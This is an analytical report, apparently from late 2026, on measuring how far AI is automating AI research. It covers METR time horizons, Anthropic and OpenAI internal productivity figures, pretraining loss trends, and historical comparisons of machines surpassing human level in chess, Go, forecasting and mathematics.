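4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

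An agent that completes 90% of ten-minute tasks, half of two-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks has a horizon of two hours. Task length is measured by how long people take, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's success rate can also vary widely among tasks of the same length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always completed a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

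The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The doubling time is 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

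Equal steps on this scale do not require equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical study of the same tasks, found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. A tenfold increase in horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of less than four minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour, so much of the progress between them was in the easier range.

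### When the tasks run out

An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which the AI fails half the time. To estimate it, METR needs enough tasks that the AI fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its suite take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence of the limit of its ability. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that METR's confidence interval for the model's horizon ran from five hours to 66. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, and growth of that size would take more than a year if the horizon doubles every four months.

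The result for Opus 4.6 also depended on which tasks METR included. About 15% of the suite is public, so a model might have seen those tasks in training. When METR (2026) left them out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, mainly because the model had done well on RE-Bench. METR thinks those scores are genuine. Since May 2026, it has warned that this suite cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

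In November, METR published results from a suite with much longer tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling every 3.6 months.

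A three-month project takes about 500 working hours, fewer than four doublings beyond a 40-hour week. At the current pace, AI would reach projects of that length in just over a year. Chan and colleagues made a similar extrapolation from earlier data and tentatively expect AI to complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. Both calculations assume that real projects resemble the test tasks, most of which have answers that a computer can check.

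### Ideas, judgement and whole projects

METR's new suite also includes tasks that need judgement. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These are only two tasks, and the first depends on the opinions of one organisation's staff. But designing evaluations is part of AI research, so the models' failure at it is better evidence about automating research than another high score in programming would be.

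AI has done better in other experiments. Chan and colleagues cite three, and in the first two AI sometimes beat human experts:

- In a study by Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), AI models were in some situations better than experts at predicting which research ideas would work.
- In an experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), AI systems working on their own found better solutions than human experts to an AI safety problem, which concerns how a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model.
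- Lu and colleagues (2026) built a system that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference.

The first result matters because a laboratory that could predict which ideas would fail would waste fewer chips testing them. The result is also compatible with METR's finding. Researchers can train and test models on predictions because an experiment shows whether a prediction was right, but there is no such check on whether a new evaluation is worth having.

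The workshop paper shows that AI can carry out the whole process from idea to manuscript. It is weaker evidence about quality because, as Chan and colleagues note, workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. A paper can also pass review without helping anyone build better AI.

AI agents still struggle with tasks that take many steps. When the research institute Ai2 (2026) tested agents on scientific work in spring 2026, one agent often completed 60–70% of the steps but still failed to finish the task. Small error rates add up over a long project. If a project has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish only 36% of projects. An agent can do much better if it notices and repairs its mistakes, as Opus 4.5 did when its first training run timed out.

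A more recent example is GPT-6 Astra, which failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks. Chan and colleagues report that experienced researchers can complete those tasks in hours or days. If human time were a good measure of difficulty, a model that can often do a week's work would manage most tasks that take hours or days. Evidently some short tasks require something that the longer test tasks do not.

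### Why high scores need not mean faster work

The best way to find out whether AI makes people more productive is a randomised trial, in which chance decides when they work with AI and when they work without it. METR ran one in 2025 with experienced software developers. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that the AI tools of early 2025 made them 19% slower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released at about that time, had a time horizon of an hour, so AI that could do many hour-long test tasks by itself still did not make experts faster at their own work.

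This result is weak evidence about AI in December 2026, when the leading horizon is about 40 times as long. Technical workers in METR's later survey reported a twofold gain, which suggests that the slowdown has ended, but they estimated the gain rather than measuring it. The trial is more useful as a warning against inferring productivity directly from a test score.

Familiarity is one reason for the gap. METR's tasks are self-contained, and the people it times have not seen them before. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project would often need less time, so AI would save them less. They may also know unwritten things about the project that an AI agent cannot use.

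Another reason is that automatic scoring misses much of what matters. SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, checks an AI's changes to real software by running tests on them. Chan and colleagues cite a March 2026 study by Whitfill, Wu, Becker and Rush, which found that many of the changes that pass would not be accepted into the project. Code can pass every test and still be hard to read or maintain, so someone has to spend time checking and rewriting it. METR also found that AI agents do substantially worse when the scoring covers the overall quality of their work, not only what an algorithm can check.

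Test designers need to run hundreds of attempts cheaply and fairly, so they choose tasks that a computer can score. But AI companies favour the same kind of task for reinforcement learning. As a result, the tests overrepresent the work at which AI is improving fastest.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the gap by comparing METR-style horizons with figures from inside two companies. At a success rate of 80%, the METR-style estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough, because Naam estimates the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on a different capabilities index, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. A constant gap of 33 times would not prevent the automation of real work but would delay it by about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current pace, though Naam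 finds that the gap is growing.

Tests can also underestimate what AI can do. On PostTrainBench, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% with OpenAI's own agent software and 7.7% with an open-source alternative. A company that builds better tools around its models, and gives them more than the benchmark's one chip and ten hours, may get better results than any public test shows.

### Testing for full automation

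In September, METR (2026) assessed whether a leading model, Claude Mythos 5.2, could fully automate AI research. It thought the model probably could not, but said it was uncertain. It judged the model to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results a computer can check.

The evidence for the step up came mainly from information supplied by Anthropic and from a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. The competition is close to real research on algorithmic efficiency, and AI has improved at it. Rank and colleagues report that in a 2025 benchmark based on it, the best agents achieved only 46% of the speed-up that people had found, even with hints.

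METR's conclusion about full automation is a judgement, not a test result. When METR (2026) assessed the previous model, Claude Mythos 5.1, it relied mostly on benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview, all from Anthropic, and ran only a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit the published summaries of both assessments, although METR approved the final text.

Average scores are a poor guide to full automation, because a system might score 95% on a broad test of research skills and still depend on people if the other 5% included deciding what to work on. A single necessary task that people can do and AI cannot is enough to rule out full automation, which is why OpenAI's debugging tasks are so informative. Confirming full automation would take a much larger experiment, in which AI systems ran a research programme for months without human help, used the same compute as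 a human team, and produced improvements at least as good as the team's.

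## Records from inside AI companies

Most figures that AI companies have published about automating their own research measure how much their staff use AI or how much code it writes. Fewer measure how fast the models improve, which matters more for the claim about speed.

### Code and research work at Anthropic

The most detailed account is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published in June 2026. By May, the company's AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure includes only lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It is conservative because the tracing misses some of Claude's work and other software generated some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

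The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat for four years. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when Claude could work alone for longer. The timing is good evidence that AI caused the increase, but Anthropic calls eightfold "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Some of the code was for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, and the engineer in charge thought the same work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would never have spent four years of an engineer's time on those fixes, so they were probably worth less than that.

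The fourfold productivity gain used in the 15% threshold calculation comes from a March poll in which Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey, it recommended a larger sample, different framing and finer answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer.

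Chan and colleagues report a figure closer to what full automation would require. They found that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The figure depends on what counts as a piece of work and how much guidance counts as high-level supervision. The work that AI completed may also have been the easiest.

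Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgement, using 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had chosen a direction that led the work astray. A model saw only the session up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. But on 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Claude is getting better at avoiding other people's mistakes, but these results don't show that it could direct a project better than the researchers do.

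### Agent use at OpenAI

OpenAI reports that median use of AI agents in its research department, measured by the tokens the agents produce, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. Fortune (2026), citing a post that OpenAI published in September, reports that the median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on computing for agents by mid-August. That would be about $150,000 over a working year.

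The September post also reports that OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that this figure counts the agents' running time in eight-hour blocks, not discoveries or successful experiments. An agent that spends eight hours on an unsuccessful approach adds as much to the total as one that finds a better training method in the same time.

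OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration* (2026), separates inputs such as agent use from outputs such as experiments and scores on a capabilities index. It also measures what agents can do without help. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

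The 46% figure can be compared with METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time. On OpenAI's research tasks, the horizon would be roughly two to four hours. On METR's newest suite, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a working week, at least ten times as long. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and the models may too, but Naam found a gap in the same direction. AI seems to be much further from taking over a company's real research than its test scores suggest.

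### Why 80% of the code does not mean five times the speed

If AI writes 80% of the code, people write only a fifth of it, but this doesn't make the company five times as fast, because coding is only part of AI research. Suppose a project used to take ten months, with five spent on coding and five on choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results. If people write a fifth of the code at their old speed and AI's share takes them no time, coding takes one month and the whole project takes six, making it about 1.67 times as fast. Even if AI wrote all of the code instantly, the other five months would remain, so the project would go at most twice as fast.

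This is the sceptics' bottleneck arithmetic, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Real gains may be smaller still, because someone has to check what AI writes. The table shows how the overall speed-up varies with the share of the work that is coding. The middle column assumes that checking AI's code takes a person half as long as writing it would have.

| Share of work that is coding | AI writes 80%, no checking | AI writes 80%, with checking | All coding is free |
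|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.25 times | 1.11 times | 1.33 times |
| 50% | 1.67 times | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 75% | 2.5 times | 1.43 times | 4 times |

As Claude produced more code at Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck, and the company now has Claude read every proposed change first. In a retrospective test, Claude's review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website. That would make it a valuable addition to human review, but not yet a replacement.

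The same arithmetic applies to the work that AI does with only high-level supervision. If that work used to take 26% of the staff's time and now takes none, they finish all their work about 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with the other 74%, so the real speedup is probably larger.

The limits in the table hold only if researchers keep doing the same mix of work. When code takes little effort to write, they can write more of it, for example by building ten versions of an idea instead of debating which one to build. That could push the gain past the limit, provided the company had enough compute to test all ten. Anthropic reports that its staff now have far more ideas and tools than they can pursue, so the bottleneck has partly moved to choosing among them.

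A company's progress also rises by less than its staff's productivity. With Forethought's median value for the effect of extra labour, four times as much labour makes software progress only about 1.5 times as fast, so a company whose researchers become four times as productive could still be improving its models at less than twice the old pace.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

That pace can be measured directly only from the models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the only published attempt by outsiders to measure it with a company's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment,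 but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

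METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The gain comes mainly from AI assisting researchers. According to Globaia's summary, AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers see "signs of life".

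Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning is a rival explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the writer points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced this method. Nobody credited that jump to AI agents, which were not good enough at the time. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025, so they may have gained from the same method a year later. METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025.

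If a new training method caused the jump, the pace of progress should have risen once and then held steady, but if AI is responsible, the pace should keep rising as the models get better at research. By nostalgebraist's reading, Anthropic's progress has been roughly steady since the jump, which fits a new training method better, but the data are sparse and cover only about a year.

Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the assessment, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Even if the estimated twofold speedup is right, a year's progress would still take six months, which is well short of an intelligence explosion.

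### What pretraining loss measures

Benchmarks become less useful for measuring progress as models approach full marks. Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any later training, is not limited in the same way. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of its assigned probability. If that probability was 10%, the loss is 2.30. If it was 50%, the loss is 0.69, and if it was 100%, the loss is zero. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over all the tokens in a text outside the training data.

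Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining as building a compressor. A computer can store a predictable text in less space, because it only has to record where the predictions were wrong. A fall in loss from 0.99 to 0.76, for example, means the same text takes up about 23% less space.

OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main figures from Pachocki's post. The last column here converts each figure into the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gives to the correct next token.

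| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing OpenAI's major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| The range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

The steps look small for such large differences in ability. Much of any program is easy to predict, so the average may improve only slightly when a model learns to predict the few tokens that depend on understanding what the program does. No point on the scale marks AGI or superintelligence. Yudkowsky, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's expectations for 0.68 to 0.70 are therefore a guess based on what happened at earlier levels.

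### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's series of 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, loss would take about five or six months to fall from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70, compared with about three years at the old rate.

The ratio is so high partly because the loss fell so slowly in the earlier period. Mowshowitz notes that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The two fitted lines imply an average fall of roughly 0.05 a year since GPT-3.5, so the recent rate is three or four times the long-run average. That is still a large acceleration, but the long-run average is the fairer comparison if OpenAI was catching up on postponed work.

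gw, who thinks that it was, gives some evidence about timing. Brockman described a model from about March 2026, known as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and the faster decline begins at about that time. Another five or six months passed before GPT-6.2, long enough for a further large training run, which outsiders estimate takes three or four months. On this account, the decline should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and compute. If AI is driving the decline, it should continue at the new rate or get faster, so the next few models will be informative.

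Pachocki's forecast fits gw's account slightly better. He thinks AI could bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, similar to the one in mathematics. If most of the 2026 decline had come from AI's discoveries, that avalanche would already have begun. AI could still have contributed by writing code and running experiments.

The acceleration could also be partly due to how it was measured. Mowshowitz reports that Ord has raised this possibility, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company also changed how it divides text into tokens, and its figures may not correct for that. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a better model could appear no better than the one before it. This could make the trend before 2026 look flatter than it was, but it would not explain the steep decline afterwards unless OpenAI changed its tokens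 again.

### Kaplan's objections

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining loss, which has also fallen over time. The two companies' figures are not directly comparable, because loss depends on the test data and on how each company divides text into tokens. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects to relying on it in the way Pachocki had proposed, with companies agreeing on limits to loss and not passing each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

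Loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, so two models with about the same loss can differ greatly in ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3, whose capability scores were 127 and 149. A limit on loss would therefore give companies a reason to seek more capability from reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also spend the time before the next limit finding better training methods, then advance quickly once they were allowed to continue.

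Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much AI progress does not show up as lower loss. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download, newer models scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than older ones with the same loss. At a fixed loss, scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies, about half of recent progress would not appear in their loss curves.

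The sevenfold acceleration in how fast loss falls does not mean that AI in general is improving seven times as fast. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's models became far more capable while their loss barely changed. In 2026 the loss fell steeply, but broader capability indexes showed no comparable change in trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer answers, a skill that loss does not measure.

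### The companies' interests and the missing figures

Only the AI companies have these data, and they have a stake in how people interpret them. When Anthropic published its June article, it was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. Evidence that Claude is building its own successors could attract investors, and it also supported Anthropic's call for an industry-wide pause.

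Companies can have reasons to understate the figures too, since faster progress can mean stricter safety obligations. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR had read and which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

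Some admissions are more credible because they do not benefit the company. In its September post, OpenAI acknowledges that it does not know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, and its November figures include the 75% failure rate on complex coding. The general trend is also credible, because two competitors report the same steep rise in AI's share of the work, and METR saw Anthropic's unredacted data. The exact multiples deserve less trust, especially those based on staff opinion or on a company's own definition of autonomous work.

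Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report standard indicators to officials and independent auditors, because existing rules either do not cover AI's use in research well or do not specify what to report. Cunningham and colleagues have a similar list of data that companies could share publicly. The most useful figures would be:

- **Algorithmic efficiency inside each company, year by year.** The public estimates differ enough to put r on either side of 1.
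- **Research spending, divided among people, data, experiments and running AI agents.** This would show whether a shortage of compute limits what extra AI labour can do.
- **The share of technical advances that AI produced.** A company could trace each improvement in a new model to the people or agents who proposed it and tested it, which would be far more informative than lines of code.
- **Loss plotted against training compute.** Raschka would like to see this for OpenAI's models. It would separate better methods from larger training runs.
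- **Where projects wait.** Records of the time spent on review, on queues for chips and on training runs would replace the assumed 50% in the worked example with a measured figure.
- **Results from randomised trials.** A company could choose at random which projects get the newest agents and compare how much each project improves the next model.

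## How quickly machines have passed from human level to far above it

Machines have already passed the best people in several fields. The useful dates for each field are when machines matched an ordinary person, when they matched the best person, and when they were clearly better than anyone. These dates give some idea of how long the step from AGI to superintelligence might take, and some evidence on whether progress stalls near human level. They are not evidence about recursive self-improvement, because human researchers did most of the work in these fields.

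### Chess and Go

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the research project AI Impacts, estimates that machines reached beginner level in 1957 and superhuman level in 2006, 49 years later. The 1957 date is poorly supported, because it comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec that apparently cites no source. His graph gives a program about 800 points on the Elo scale, while another puts a machine above 1,000 in about 1950, several years before anyone had written a complete chess program. An average player has about 1,500 points. The Swedish Chess Computer Association's yearly ratings, as summarised in *A closer look at chess scalings*, begin in 1984 with a machine at 1,631, so machines had reached the average player's level by then at the latest.

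IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match does not prove that a machine is the stronger player overall. AI Impacts therefore says programs overtook humans in 2006, when one called Rybka reached a rating of 2,902. Kasparov's rating was 2,851, and no human had passed 2,882 by 2020. The other analysis of the Swedish ratings puts the change only a year earlier. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3,558.

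The top rating on the Swedish list rose by about 58 points a year between 1984 and 2006 and by about 47 a year from then until 2020. Progress therefore didn't stall at the world champion's level or speed up after it. At that rate, programs gained a 400-point lead over the best human rating, which means odds of ten to one, in about 2014. Programs had taken half a century to get from beginner to champion, and they took another eight years to get clearly past the champion. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the human range is so small that machines will pass through it quickly.

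Go programs also improved slowly for decades. The first dates from 1968, and programs were better than beginners by 1987, according to Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), another AI Impacts history. In early 2015 the best programs still played like strong amateurs. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015, Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016, and the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. In October 2017 DeepMind presented a version that had won 89 of 100 games against the one that beat Ke Jie.

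On the Elo scale, 89 wins in 100 is a lead of about 363 points. Chess programs took almost eight years to gain that much after passing the best humans, while DeepMind announced its gain in Go within five months. The comparison is rough, because a program can be unusually good at beating an earlier version of itself. Still, Go programs went from strong amateur to clearly superhuman in less than three years, which shows how much a new method can change the pace. DeepMind had combined neural networks with older search techniques and spent far more on computing than earlier Go programmers could.

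### Recognising images

AI Impacts (2020) also covers ImageNet, a test in which programs label photographs using a thousand categories. Programs took three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. They reached the trained level in 2015, when a Microsoft system had an error rate of 4.9%, compared with 5.1% for a researcher who had practised the task.

People's scores on this test vary mostly with how well they know the categories, which include more than a hundred breeds of dog. It is also hard to say when programs became clearly superhuman, because an error rate of 5% cannot fall very far and some of the remaining errors come from mistakes in the test's labels.

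### Forecasting

Forecasting world events requires reading the news and weighing conflicting evidence. The forecasting platform Metaculus has compared AI bots with professional forecasters since 2024. A team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, and the bots cannot see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combines each team's forecasts and scores them by the logarithm of the probability the team gave to what happened. A 20-point lead on a yes-or-no question means the leading team gave the true outcome a probability about 22% higher than the other team did, for example 73% instead of 60%.

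| Tournament | Professionals' average lead, in points per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The last figure, from Wilson's (2026) *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, is like the difference between 60.2% and 60%, far too small to be statistically significant. The earlier figures are also noisy. In the second quarter of 2025 the 95% confidence interval ran from 11 to 29 points, and Metaculus thinks the true gap could have been about 15 points throughout the first four tournaments. Either way, the bots showed no clear improvement for a year and then almost closed the gap over the following year.

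The best individual forecasters may still be ahead. In summer 2026 four of the ten professionals beat every bot, though Wilson also reports that professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. In a separate Metaculus contest open to everyone, a bot led on 20 August and AI systems held half of the top ten places. De Neufville (2026) gives those standings in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. De Neufville, a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but admits to having changed position.

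On ForecastBench, another comparison, language models forecast better than the median member of the public by October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate from old questions to new ones.

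Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, disputes the result. Its *Not So Fast* argues that an AI that follows prediction markets will overreact to news whenever the markets do, and that AI has not equalled superforecasters in the company's own small sample of client work. The company also cites large leads for professionals at Metaculus, which the 2026 tournaments no longer show. The objection to using forecasts from 2024 is fair, though, and only new human forecasts can settle it.

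### Mathematics

Machines moved from human level to far above it even faster in mathematics. They had reached ordinary human level by 2025 at the latest, when GPT-5 got full marks in school and early university mathematics. In July of that year, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, which was enough for a gold medal. A year later, a model from the Chinese company RedNote got all 42 points, the first perfect score by an AI (Chen, 2026, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*).

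Olympiad problems have known solutions and a time limit of hours. Research problems have neither, and in June 2026 AI was still behind the best people at them. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reports that the best model solved six of ten problems that mathematicians had kept out of public view. Larger results followed within months:

- **8 September 2026.** OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for smooth fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that they can, and says that the question had been open for roughly 90 years.
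- **20 November 2026.** Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, made with Claude. The same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on Navier–Stokes, as Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, recounts.

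AI took 14 months to go from winning gold medals in a school contest to solving a problem that had defeated mathematicians for 90 years. Part of that jump came from scale. OpenAI used an unreleased model and 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026). If every agent ran the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work, as much as one person working full-time for about 440 years. The result therefore doesn't show whether one agent had more insight than a leading mathematician, though that hardly matters to anyone who only wants the problem solved.

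The Riemann proof, which addressed the hardest known problem, depended more on human direction. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October were on lesser problems and came from a single prompt.

### How far above is a matter of scale

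| Field | Ordinary human level | Best human level | Clearly beyond any human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | by 1984 | 2005–06 | about 2014 |
| Go | after 1987 | 2016–17 | late 2017 |
| Labelling photographs | about 2012 | 2015 | no agreed date |
| Forecasting | by October 2025 | about level in mid-2026 | not yet |
| Solving stated mathematical problems | by 2025 | during 2026 | autumn 2026 |

The last column depends on what counts as "clearly". Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the best chess program of 2020, rated only 23% higher than the best human ever, had odds of about 49 to one against that player. From 2006 to 2020, the top program's rating rose in roughly a straight line, which means those odds doubled about every two and a half years.

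The program was rated about 680 points above the best human, which is about half the best human's lead of about 1,380 points over the average player. Ordinary players could not have noticed the program's lead by playing, because they would lose practically every game to either the program or the best human.

Forecasting has no such scale. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record means nothing if the questions were easy, so forecasters can only be ranked against one another. When much of the outcome is chance, even the best forecaster can only get so far ahead. The olympiad can hide a machine's lead because the maximum score is 42, and full marks don't show whether the machine could have solved much harder problems. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026) reports that seven of the 666 human contestants matched the machine's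 full marks in 2026.

A large lead in skill does not always bring a large lead in results. Ord notes that even an optimal reasoner can lose an unbalanced game, and a chess program that starts without its queen can still lose to a grandmaster. We could infer little about a superintelligence's power over people from its lead in points unless we also knew what each side started with.

### What carries over to other work

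In the fields where machines are far ahead, answers can be checked quickly. The result of a Go program's game is clear within minutes. Alpöge's proof is an extreme case in mathematics. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, and would fill more than 250,000 pages if written out for people. Yet volunteers confirmed it in about a day, as described in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They established that the formal statement was the right one, the code ran without errors and proved exactly that statement, and several independent checking programs accepted the proof.

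Nobody yet understands the proof, and Torres stresses that the checks do not explain it. AI is now ahead of everyone if the aim of mathematics is to settle questions, but most of the work on this result is still to come if the aim is for people to understand why the answers are true.

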